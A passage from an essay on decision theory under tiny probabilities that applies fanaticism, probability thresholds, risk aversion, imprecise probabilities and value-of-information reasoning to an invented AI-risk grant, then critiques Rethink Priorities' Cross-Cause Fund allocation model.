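| 5% | 4,000 | −2,000 |
| 10% | 8,000 | −4,000 |

The standard deviation is about 2,600 lives within the original model and 1,300 within the relocation model, while the two models' averages differ by 6,800 lives. With equal weights, the choice of model accounts for nearly three quarters of the total variance. Further research on the baseline risk would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, and the money would be better spent finding out whether companies would relocate.

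Like all the other tests, this comparison depends on the input ranges. A wide enough range for the share of the risk would make the spread within the original model larger than the gap. The author should still report the models separately when they disagree about the sign, so that readers know the programme might do harm. The funder could write that the programme saves lives for $500 each if AI companies stay, causes 2,000 expected deaths if they leave, and is better than malaria nets only for someone who thinks the chance of their leaving is below 60%.

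## Deciding when the number remains weak

The probability of making a difference still depends on two guesses, and the funder must still spend its $2 million on something. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices. The table applies them to the group's original estimate, a 5 in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion people, and to the alternative of buying malaria nets, which would save 400 people for certain.

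| Rule | What the funder does |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, however small the probability | Funds the programme, which saves 4,000 expected lives |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 100,000 | Buys nets if the rule applies to the programme's chance of making a difference, but funds the programme if it applies to the catastrophe |
| Give extra weight to bad results | Buys nets if the bad result is a wasted grant, but funds the programme if it is the catastrophe |
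| Use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case | Buys nets |
| Use a range of probabilities and allow any option that might be best | May do either |

### Maximising expected value regardless

The usual argument for maximising expected value is that someone who makes the same bet many times will almost certainly average close to its expected value. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that this should persuade all but the most risk-averse people, because when they think about a long series of decisions, they would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

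The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not long enough for their long shots to average out. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that this is a good point about decisions that affect only your own life. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

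This reply doesn't work well for the invented programme, because there is only one catastrophe to prevent. If the effects added up, 100,000 such programmes would remove the whole 5% risk for $200 billion. There would still be a 95% chance that the catastrophe was never going to happen and the money prevented nothing. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would restore the long-run argument, but few funders will want to rely on that.

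The main objection to the rule is that following it can mean giving up a certain benefit for an almost certain failure. In Wilkinson's example, you can spend $2,000 either on nets, which will save one life, or on research into a form of computing that might one day support infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson uses the term "fanaticism" for the general principle that, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats this as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory and defends a more moderate rule.

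### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you 10 years, then one with a 99.8% chance of giving you 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value, which seems an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, your ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

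Any theory that ranks such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- Timidity, which means that in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If timidity is false, a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Starting from a certain gain, we can then build a chain of gambles, each better than the last, that brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain gain, which is what recklessness means.

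Beckstead and Thomas think each of the three has unwelcome consequences. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can yield, and a winner would always give up the prize to play again. They show that every reckless theory has this kind of problem. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward that is certain.

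Timid theories have strange results too. Suppose value has an upper limit, and 10 billion years of happy life would bring you very close to it. You would then have to choose a coin toss for 10 billion happy years over a coin toss for 10^80 happy years if losing the larger gamble meant one extra second of misery.

The invented programme is a much worse bargain than the devil's. Getting from 400 certain lives to a 5 in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion would take about 14,500 trades, each cutting the probability by 0.1% and increasing the number of people saved by only about 0.12%. A funder could refuse those terms without being timid, or accept them without being reckless. The trilemma matters more to a funder who counts future people, because the number who could be saved can then grow almost without limit.

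### Wilkinson's defence, premise by premise

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value, though he does assume that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it. His simplest argument resembles the devil's trades. It relies on transitivity and the premise that a large enough prize can always make up for some small proportional cut in probability. Wilkinson admits that critics may find it easier to reject this second premise than to accept fanaticism, so he offers three more arguments.

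One argument for fanaticism depends on scale independence, the premise that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Suppose fanaticism is false and, at some tiny probability, no prize is large enough for a chance at it to beat saving 400 people for certain. If a chance at some prize, at that same probability, beats saving 40 people for certain, then scale independence implies that the same chance at ten times the prize beats saving 400, which contradicts the assumption. A critic of fanaticism who accepts that some prize is large enough to beat saving 40 must therefore give up scale independence.

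The critic can avoid this by saying that any certain gain, however small, is at least as good as any prize at that probability. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

The next argument relies on background independence, the premise that adding the same value to every possible result doesn't change which gamble is better. Critics who reject this premise must accept that the choice between nets and research can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

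Critics who accept it still have a problem because of stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. On its own, the principle can't rank nets against a long shot, since nets are more likely to save 400 people and the long shot is more likely to save billions.

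But nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains. Once the critic adds this uncertainty to both options, the long shot can have the better chance of reaching every level of total value. This would be true of the invented programme if the uncertainty followed a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with half the probability within 800 million lives of the centre. The critic would then have to prefer the programme to nets because of uncertainty about events that neither option affects.

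In his last argument, Wilkinson moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists could resolve it. The critic knows in advance that, whatever the archaeologists found, the long shot would be no better than the certain gain, yet has to say that the long shot is better until they finish digging.

I would put most weight on these last two arguments if the probability were known.

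All four take the tiny probability as given, but the funder has no source for two of the inputs behind its estimate of 5 in 10 million.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. Nicholas Smith defends it on the practical grounds that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any decision rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a nearly zero probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold for ignoring probabilities is itself a rule, so people must tolerate small errors in that too. They may then ignore probabilities up to twice the threshold, then three times, until they may ignore probabilities of any size.

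Intuition is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* looks for a justification for rounding down in what people know, and distinguishes two types of low probability that they might round down. This approach suits the invented programme better than a threshold based only on size, because the problem with the programme's 5 in 10 million is that nobody measured it.

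Ignoring every improbable outcome can also leave nothing to consider. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, one ticket will win, but each has only a one-in-a-million chance. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that supporters of the rule therefore need a way to tell which improbable outcomes to ignore, and that finding one leads to new problems.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, tail discounting, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution, except to break ties. It still gives odd results near the threshold, where creating 10^80 lives can be no better than creating one life with a very slightly higher probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A funder with a threshold of 1 in 100,000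 would have no reason to prefer a programme with a 5 in a million chance of working to one with a 5 in a billion chance.

The funder also has to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. The programme's chance of making a difference is well below 1 in 100,000, but the chance of the catastrophe is 5%. If the funder ignores only improbable states of the world, it keeps the catastrophe in the calculation. The programme then lowers the risk from 5% to 4.99995% and saves 4,000 expected lives, as before. But this version offers no protection against Thornley's stranger, who claims that he can fix a coin toss between heaven and hell, because no threshold would exclude a 50% chance of hell.

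### One campaign or a hundred

Suppose the funder ignores any chance below 5% that a campaign causes a law. A single campaign with a 1% chance then counts for nothing. But if the funder considers a hundred independent campaigns for different laws, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. The funder would turn down every campaign separately but might fund all hundred together, although nothing about any of them has changed.

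The same thing happens with the programme's overall chance of making a difference. A hundred programmes with independent effects would together have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is above the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The funder can also get a different answer for a single programme by applying the threshold to each input separately. The three inputs are 1%, 0.1% and 5%, all above the threshold, but their product is below it.

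*Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) points out a similar problem with grouping people, which is that ignoring small probabilities for each person can give a different answer from ignoring them for a whole population. If a vaccine gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of being saved, it will save about 8,000 of them, but someone who rounds each person's chance down to zero would say that it saves nobody. The invented law, however, saves either everybody or nobody, so grouping people doesn't raise the chance that it works.

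One way to choose the group is to take everything a person does in a lifetime. As a first attempt, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring an event if you would expect it to happen less than once in your life. That would exclude the invented programme, since a funder would need to make 2 million such grants to expect one success. But it would also exclude seat belts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends ignoring small probabilities, compares the tiny risk of a crash on one car journey with a lifetime risk of 1 in 100, and even the lifetime risk amounts to less than one expected crash.

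Larger groups make thresholds easier to pass. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary, that people can discount small probabilities and still care about improving the distant future. A funder's most defensible group is probably the grants it will actually make, plus those of others who follow the same policy. The funder should also check whether the grants would succeed or fail independently. If one election will decide all hundred campaigns, the chance of getting at least one law may be little more than 1%.

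### Giving extra weight to bad results

Risk-averse rules keep every outcome but change how much each one counts. In the version developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a gamble that saves x people with probability p, and otherwise nobody, is worth

r(p) × x,

where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of saving 100 people is worth only 25 certain lives.

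With r(p) = p², the invented programme is worth 0.002 lives, compared with 400 for nets. Much milder risk aversion is enough to favour nets: if r(p) is p raised to some power, any power above about 1.16 will do. At that level, a 50% chance of saving 100 people is worth as much as saving 45 people for certain, so someone who seems almost neutral about ordinary gambles would turn the programme down.

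That calculation applies risk aversion to the difference the grant makes. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes this from risk aversion about outcomes, which is a special concern to avoid the worst states of the world. Applying risk aversion to outcomes instead reverses the conclusion about the invented programme. Without the programme, people survive with a probability of 95%, and the programme raises that by 5 in 10 million. When r(p) = p², an increase near 95% counts 1.9 times as much as it would in an ordinary expected-value calculation, so the programme is worth about 7,600 lives instead of the original 4,000.

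Caring about outcomes seems easier to defend, because the people at risk gain nothing from this particular funder getting the credit for saving them. Aversion to making no difference also brings back the grouping problem. With a power of 1.2, one programme is worth about 220 lives, so the funder prefers nets. A hundred programmes with additive effects are worth about 55,000 lives, so the funder prefers them to nets, which would save 40,000. But a funder that wants to avoid wasting donors' money has a reason to care about the difference it makes, particularly if it promised them results.

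Risk aversion as Buchak models it doesn't prevent recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the weight it gives a probability, r(p), is above zero whenever p is, so a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny probability unless something else limits the prize's value.

### A range in place of a single probability

All the rules so far require a single probability, and the funder may not believe its evidence supports one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose the funder will say only that the programme's chance of making a difference is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million.

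| Probability of making a difference | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $25,000 |
| 5 in 100 million (break-even) | 400 | $5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $250 |

The range includes the break-even value, so the funder needs a further rule. Under a cautious rule, the funder compares the lowest expected value of each option, which is 80 lives for the programme and 400 for the nets, and so buys nets. A permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, and both options qualify.

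The cautious rule gives the most pessimistic expert a veto. The two experts the funder asked about the law said 1% and one in a million, which imply 40,000 and 4 expected lives. The rule uses only the 4, so the optimist could raise their estimate from 1% to 100% without changing the decision. This suits a funder who wants to avoid being talked into projects, but it prevents them from funding almost any new kind of project.

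The permissive rule can let a funder make a series of choices that leaves it worse off, whichever probability is right. For example, the rule allows a funder to switch from the programme to nets, and then from nets to a version of the programme that is 10% less effective. A funder can avoid this by taking its earlier choices into account, though the rule doesn't require it to.

Rethink Priorities describes a middle course of penalising an option when its probabilities mostly reflect ignorance, but the size of the penalty would also be an unsourced number.

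### Effects nobody can weigh

A funder who uses a range still assumes that the estimate includes the effects that matter. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about the effects left out. In simple cases, an action could have huge unforeseen effects, but there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so it seems reasonable to let them cancel. In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other.

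In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows why the effects might not cancel out. A mugger warns a descendant of Pascal that driving to one shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop has calming blue packaging, which might stop some future leader from making a rash decision, and proposes treating the two probabilities as equal. The mugger answers that two far-fetched stories needn't be equally likely, and that even the smallest difference would decide where an expected-value maximiser should shop.

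For the invented funder, a change of 5 in 100 million in the risk of AI catastrophe would matter as much as the 400 lives. Nobody knows whether buying $2 million of nets raises or lowers the risk by that much through its effects on population, politics or economic growth. Cluelessness is therefore a problem for the nets as well as the programme, and a funder can't escape it by choosing the option with better data.

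There may also be effects that nobody has thought of. Grossi's 2025 commentary and Lohn's 2026 proposal both treat these separately from uncertainty about known possibilities. If such effects could raise or lower the risk by as much as the programme is claimed to change it, the funder's range for the programme runs from zero to twice the original estimate. Nets could also have unknown effects of the same size, so the permissive rule then allows the funder to fund the programme, buy nets or do nothing.

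The same reasoning would imply indifference about almost every large decision, which is a reason to doubt that it settles what to do. A funder can still reasonably act on the effects it knows about, as long as it keeps looking for others. But it can't then claim that its expected-value estimate covers everything the programme might do.

### Paying to find out

Sometimes the funder can buy better information before choosing. Suppose the programme's true probability of making a difference is equally likely to be 1 in a million or zero. The average is 5 in 10 million, as in the original estimate, so a funder who can't find out more should fund the programme, which saves 4,000 lives in expectation.

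If the funder could learn the answer first, it would fund the programme when the answer was 1 in a million, saving 8,000 expected lives, and buy nets when it was zero, saving 400. The average is

(8,000 + 400) / 2 = 4,200,

which is 200 lives better than choosing without the information. At $5,000 a life, the answer is worth up to $1 million, or half the cost of the programme.

That is the value of a perfect answer. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the result is negative, there is still a 20% chance that the programme works, which is worth 1,600 expected lives. The funder would fund the programme anyway, so the study is worth nothing. It is worth buying only if it is right more than 95% of the time, and even at 99% it is worth 160 lives, or $800,000.

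Research is more valuable when the programme might do harm. If AI companies stay, the programme saves 4,000 expected lives, but if they move abroad, it causes 2,000 expected deaths. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it saves 1,000 lives on average. A funder who knew which would happen could save 2,200 on average. That information is therefore worth 1,200 additional lives, or $6 million, which is three times the cost of the programme. In this case, a study that is right 80% of the time would be worth $3 million, because a finding that the companies would move would change the funder's decision.

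### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Another way to avoid depending on tiny probabilities of enormous value is to look for a case for action that doesn't need them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley make such a case for spending by the US government. They count only American lives and value them as US agencies already do in decisions about road safety and pollution. They think an argument based on future generations would commit governments to sacrifices that voters would never accept.

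Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They then propose a ten-year package of measures against all three, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.

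1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If all the benefits arrive after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is larger than the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of a 0.5-point cut, and less cautious values for a life and the discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

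The estimate of 0.1 percentage points remains unsourced. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that match everything we know about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives no evidence for it. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the cautious version of the argument fails if the true figure is half their estimate.

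The pandemic measures have better support than the AI measures. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented pandemics like COVID-19, which happen about once a century and cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. There is no similar record to support the AI measures, which account for up to $10 billion of the package, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from them.

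A government using these values would break even on the invented programme if it had a 3 in a billion chance of making a difference. That is about a sixteenth of the private funder's break-even probability, because the government will pay millions of dollars to save a life, while the funder can save one for $5,000. Somebody still has to justify even this tiny probability, and the sceptical expert's answer implies only 5 in 10 billion. A private funder can't rely on the government's conclusion, because the whole package would cost up to $80,000 per expected life saved worldwide, far more than nets.

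### What a funding memo should state

Beckstead and Thomas argue that averaging these rules' recommendations fails if the averaging itself follows expected utility theory, because any confidence in a reckless rule then makes the whole average reckless. A funder who can't decide between the rules still has to choose one, and should state that choice in the memo.

| The memo should state | Entry for the invented programme |
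|---|---|
| The rule, and whose lives count | Maximise expected value, counting people alive today |
| Whether the funder judged the grant alone or as part of a group | Alone |
| Each probability, with its source or the word "guess" | Baseline risk: 5%, from a 2023 survey. Chance of causing the law: 1%, the director's guess. Share of the risk removed: 0.1%, no source found |
| What would have to be true for the grant to match the alternative | The law removes 0.01% of the risk, if the other two numbers are right |
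| The result under each model | $500 per life saved if companies stay, 2,000 expected deaths if they leave |
| A reasonable rule that gives a different answer | Judging each option by its worst case, which favours nets |
| What could change the decision, and what it is worth to find out | Whether companies would relocate, worth up to $6 million if the odds are even |

The memo should also record who made each guess and when, so that somebody can ask them about it later. If possible, the funder should write down the rule before it sees the estimate. Otherwise it can justify funding the projects it likes by their expected value and reject the others because their probabilities are too small.

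## How one grant-making fund handles these numbers

Rethink Priorities, which set the 1.5-basis-point threshold, now uses a model of this kind to direct donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, pools donors' money and divides it among eight other funds, which cover global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. One of the eight makes grants on AI safety. Rethink Priorities says the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. A companion tool, the Donor Compass, lets donors enter their own assumptions and see how the split would change.

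The model requires the same kinds of numbers the invented funder uses, such as how much a grant reduces extinction risk and how likely it is to backfire. Rethink Priorities publishes much of its reasoning, so outsiders can check which numbers have sources and how much the unsourced ones affect the results.

### The 2023 model

The organisation released an earlier model in 2023, a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 draws. In each draw, the model also decided at random whether the project succeeded, did nothing or backfired. For a large project on AI misalignment, it came with these placeholders, which users could change:

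- The project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect.
- If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is harmful.
- A harmful effect is 30% as large as a good one.

The expected effect, as a share of what a certain success would achieve, is therefore

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6%. The chance of harm takes away 13% of the expected benefit. If a harmful effect were as large as a good one, it would take away 43%.

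The invented group's model leaves out the chance that the project does harm. With the same 30% chance of a harmful effect, and harm 30% as large as the benefit, its estimate would fall from 4,000 expected lives saved to 2,440, at about $820 each. Nobody has measured how often AI safety projects backfire, so these placeholders are no better sourced than the group's numbers, but they prompt users to consider the possibility.

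Rethink Priorities found that much of the expected value in its model, even for fairly ordinary projects, came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on the model's charts, yet accounted for a large part of the average. By default, the model counted only the next thousand years. When users allowed a longer future, the estimated value of reducing extinction risk switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

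The invented programme shows why this happens. It prevents the catastrophe in 5 of every 10 million draws, so about 93% of runs with 150,000 draws would show no benefit.

More draws would fix that, but the value of preventing extinction depended mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space, and nobody has data on either. The model also drew each input independently of the others. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, their expected value could be massively negative. The organization concluded that the model was inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes.

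### From simulations to an allocation

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the current model, which produces an allocation in four steps.

1. Simulate each fund's effects thousands to millions of times, in units that suit its work, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted.
2. Define several worldviews. Each is a set of moral and factual assumptions, with a credence that states how much confidence the modellers have in it.
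3. Score every fund under every worldview.
4. Divide the budget in steps of $2 million, each going to the funds that then look best. A fund's score falls as it receives money, because it pays for its best opportunities first.

The model sorts effects into six periods, starting at 0, 5, 10, 20, 100 and 500 years from now. Each worldview includes two factors for each period, on a scale from 0, which leaves the period out, to 1, which counts it in full. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade, or for a future that is smaller than the model assumed. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that any guess about whether the effects are good or bad is arbitrary.

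A worldview also covers how much each kind of benefit counts, how likely it is that various animals matter morally, and how advanced AI will change each fund's cost-effectiveness. It has a sceptical profile, which gives less weight to the most extreme simulations because they may be wrong, and a risk profile, which can penalise a fund for the chance that it achieves nothing or does harm.

The model then combines the worldviews into one allocation. It currently uses six methods, down from nine at launch. For example, maximising expected choiceworthiness averages the worldviews' scores, while Nash bargaining treats the worldviews as negotiators who must agree on a split. Each method allocates the whole budget, assumed to be $200 million, and the final allocation is a weighted average of the six results.

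### A worked allocation

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* presents several examples that use an earlier version of the model and data from March 2026. In the simplest, a donor has $10 million and a single worldview, which is risk-neutral and gives no weight to animals. Under this worldview, effects in the first five years count in full, and effects beyond 500 years count at a tenth of their value.

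GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that, 65 in the following 80, and none later. After discounting, these add up to about 12,900. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring the fund's total score to 20,024.

Sentinel Bio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics and similar risks, scores about 10^31 because its grants might save all future generations. It receives the whole $10 million. With $100 million, the model allocates $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to a nuclear safety fund because of diminishing returns.

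The zeros in GiveWell's later periods contribute to this gap. Saving a child today will affect who is alive in 500 years, but the model leaves out such indirect effects, as Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges. Testing other discount factors would not reveal the omission, because any factor multiplied by zero is zero.

A commenter on the launch announcement asked whether the results were very sensitive to the weight, zero or otherwise, given to the period beyond 500 years. Rethink Priorities confirmed that they could be, because any weight "meaningfully above zero" gives work on extinction risk a very large score. In the example, lowering the weight from a tenth to one in a trillion would still leave Sentinel Bio with a score of about 10^20.

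The organisation addresses this by including worldviews that disagree. At launch, 5 of the 14 worldviews gave no weight to effects more than 100 years away, and together they held 30% of the credence. Including them makes the allocation less extreme, but the result depends on that 30% figure. If each worldview receives a share of the budget equal to its credence, each percentage point of credence is worth $2 million, the full cost of the hypothetical programme.

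### Discounting the best 2.5% of outcomes

One profile counts every outcome in full up to the 97.5th percentile and gives rapidly falling weight to anything better. In the walkthrough, the weight of an outcome at percentile p is

e^(−ln(100) × (p − 97.5) / 1.5).

The weight is 1 at the 97.5th percentile and 0.01 at the 99th, and the model sets it to zero by the 99.9th. The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.98. This adjustment greatly changes the scores.

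| Fund | Neutral about risk | With the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear safety | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The whole $10 million now goes to GiveWell. The walkthrough attributes the negative scores to the model treating the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but scores can turn negative even when the most likely outcome is no effect. With the 2023 placeholders, the good outcomes make up only 1.9% of the total, so they all fall within the discounted 2.5%. If they are equally good, they keep less than 3% of their weight on average, while the harmful outcomes keep all of theirs.

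The AI fund's two scores and the formula imply that the profile removes about 2.8 × 10^31 in value and leaves about −2.7 × 10^31. The fund's positive score under the neutral profile is the sum of these two amounts, which nearly cancel. If the gains in the tail were just 4% smaller, the score would be about zero.

The allocation depends heavily on how the donor combines the two profiles. If a donor gives 80% credence to the sceptical worldview and 20% to the neutral one, and splits the money in those proportions, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything. Sentinel Bio's average score is positive as long as the neutral worldview has more than about 4% of the credence, whereas the AI fund would need about 96%.

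For the invented programme, the effect of the profile depends on what each simulation records.

| Each simulation records | Expected lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the programme averts the catastrophe | 0 | No benefit counted |
| Whether it causes the law, with the average benefit of such a law | 12 | About $160,000 |
| The expected benefit, given one possible set of inputs | 1,400 | About $1,400 |

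In the first row, the whole benefit lies far above the 99.9th percentile, so the profile gives it no weight. In the second, the benefit lies in the best 1% of outcomes and keeps about 0.3% of its value. The last row uses the earlier simulation in which each input's 90% range spans a factor of 100 and the group's figures are means. Every draw in that simulation has some expected benefit, and the programme keeps about 35% of its value and still beats malaria nets.

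A funder that discounts extreme estimates because it distrusts them should apply the discount to the distribution of expected effects, since a 1% chance of success isn't an error in the estimate, but one that simply dislikes long shots should apply it to the outcomes. The methodology page describes the sceptical profile in terms of distrust, which favours the first approach, the milder of the two.

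Like a probability threshold, the profile treats a single campaign differently from a group. If a fund supported a hundred independent campaigns like the invented one, and each simulation recorded how many laws they caused, about 93% of their benefit would still count, compared with 0.3% for one campaign alone. Rethink Priorities scores whole funds, so its results partly depend on how many projects each fund supports and whether those projects tend to succeed or fail together.

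Rethink Priorities describes the 2.5% cut-off as a judgement call and says that another threshold would have given different results. If the weight began to fall at the 99th percentile instead, at the same rate, the 12 lives in the table would become about 1,200, and the programme would be three times as good as nets rather than much worse.

### Guesses about risk and tractability

According to the methodology page, nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction between AI, biological and nuclear threats, and small changes in the shares can move large parts of the allocation. It is also uncertain how much particular grants can reduce these risks. Rethink Priorities consulted experts in its network and asks readers to treat the results as informed estimates. The fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, says the split between its catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the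 rest of the allocation.

The model also assumes that humanity is living through a time of perils, a period of high risk that will later fall. This makes reducing risk now far more valuable than it would be if the risk never fell. Rethink Priorities accepts that the future may not follow this pattern and calls the assumption a weakness. It made the assumption partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly because many people who work on these risks believe it.

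Another input, at launch, was a 40% cut in the effectiveness of work outside AI, to allow for the ways AI could make it pointless. One commenter doubted that this justified giving 46% of the money to animal welfare. The organisation's chief executive, Marcus Davis, replied that he had settled on 40% after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. He also reported that raising the cut to 90% would not direct much more money to AI safety. If so, the 40% figure is poorly sourced but matters little, at least when the other inputs stay fixed.

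Estimates for better-studied work also include guesses. To estimate how many hens a cage-free campaign helps per dollar, the researchers combined two figures. One, from a charity evaluator, ranged from 2 to 44. The other started from a campaign group's count of 2. The researchers multiplied this count by 6 to 15 because campaigns make changes happen sooner, then cut the result by 70% because new money probably achieves less than past spending did. They called the 70% a rough guess. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

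A sensitivity analysis could show which of these guesses matter most. In May, Rethink Priorities said it would release a detailed one soon. In mid-November, six months after the launch, it still answered a question about sensitivity by telling readers to check back soon. In another answer on the same page, it said that sensitivity analyses already show which assumptions change the allocation most. Donors can test assumptions themselves with the Donor Compass, but that is a poor substitute for a published analysis that varies many inputs together.

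The published descriptions also conflict on how the model handles uncertainty. The methodology page says all inputs have probability distributions, while the FAQ says most are still point estimates. This affects how to read any sensitivity analysis, because an input with a single value adds nothing to the spread of the results.

### The case for explicit models

Rethink Priorities argues that people who don't use a model still rely on the same assumptions. They have to weigh human lives against animal suffering and near benefits against distant ones, and nobody can do this in their head consistently for many options. A written model lets other people see each assumption and change it. The FAQ also points out that words like "unlikely" conceal the huge difference between a 1% and a 0.001% chance of success.

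One exchange about the hens supports this argument. A commenter asked how the researchers had reached a published range of 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar. While explaining the calculation, a researcher noticed that the 22 should have been 29 and corrected it. The researcher could find the mistake because there was a calculation to check, which there would not have been if the estimate were only an intuition that cage-free campaigns are a good bet.

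Modellers choose their inputs, and they can keep adjusting a cut-off or a credence until the allocation looks sensible. The FAQ therefore goes too far when it says that modelling is the opposite of fudging because modellers have to accept whatever result they get. Davis argues more convincingly that deliberately biasing the outcome is difficult because many inputs affect it in ways that are hard to predict. Fixing the inputs before running the model would provide more protection.

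The FAQ also defends the cost of modelling with a faulty calculation. It says that when a funder allocates hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on the model. But 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. With that budget, an improvement would have to be at least 0.5% to be worth $1 million. That is still plausible if some causes are many times as effective as others.

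On false precision, Rethink Priorities concedes that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible as the one it publishes. It gives a single allocation because donors can't use a range to decide where to give. That is a good reason to choose one, but the fund could still publish the range beside it.

### Objections from critics

One critic worried about who had built the model. He had asked Claude, an AI system, to rank the researchers' interests, and the ranking showed many advocates for animal welfare but nobody with a special interest in global health. Davis answered that the ranking covered the wrong people and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He accepted that every organisation in the field, including his own, was biased, and asked critics to point to specific inputs that were wrong.

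It is fair to ask someone to show that a sourced number is wrong, but this is harder to do with a guess. The guesser's background therefore matters, and the best response is to ask people with different backgrounds and publish all their answers. Davis said he would like to improve the AI discount with a formal survey or a Delphi panel, and the same approach would suit the inputs on extinction risk.

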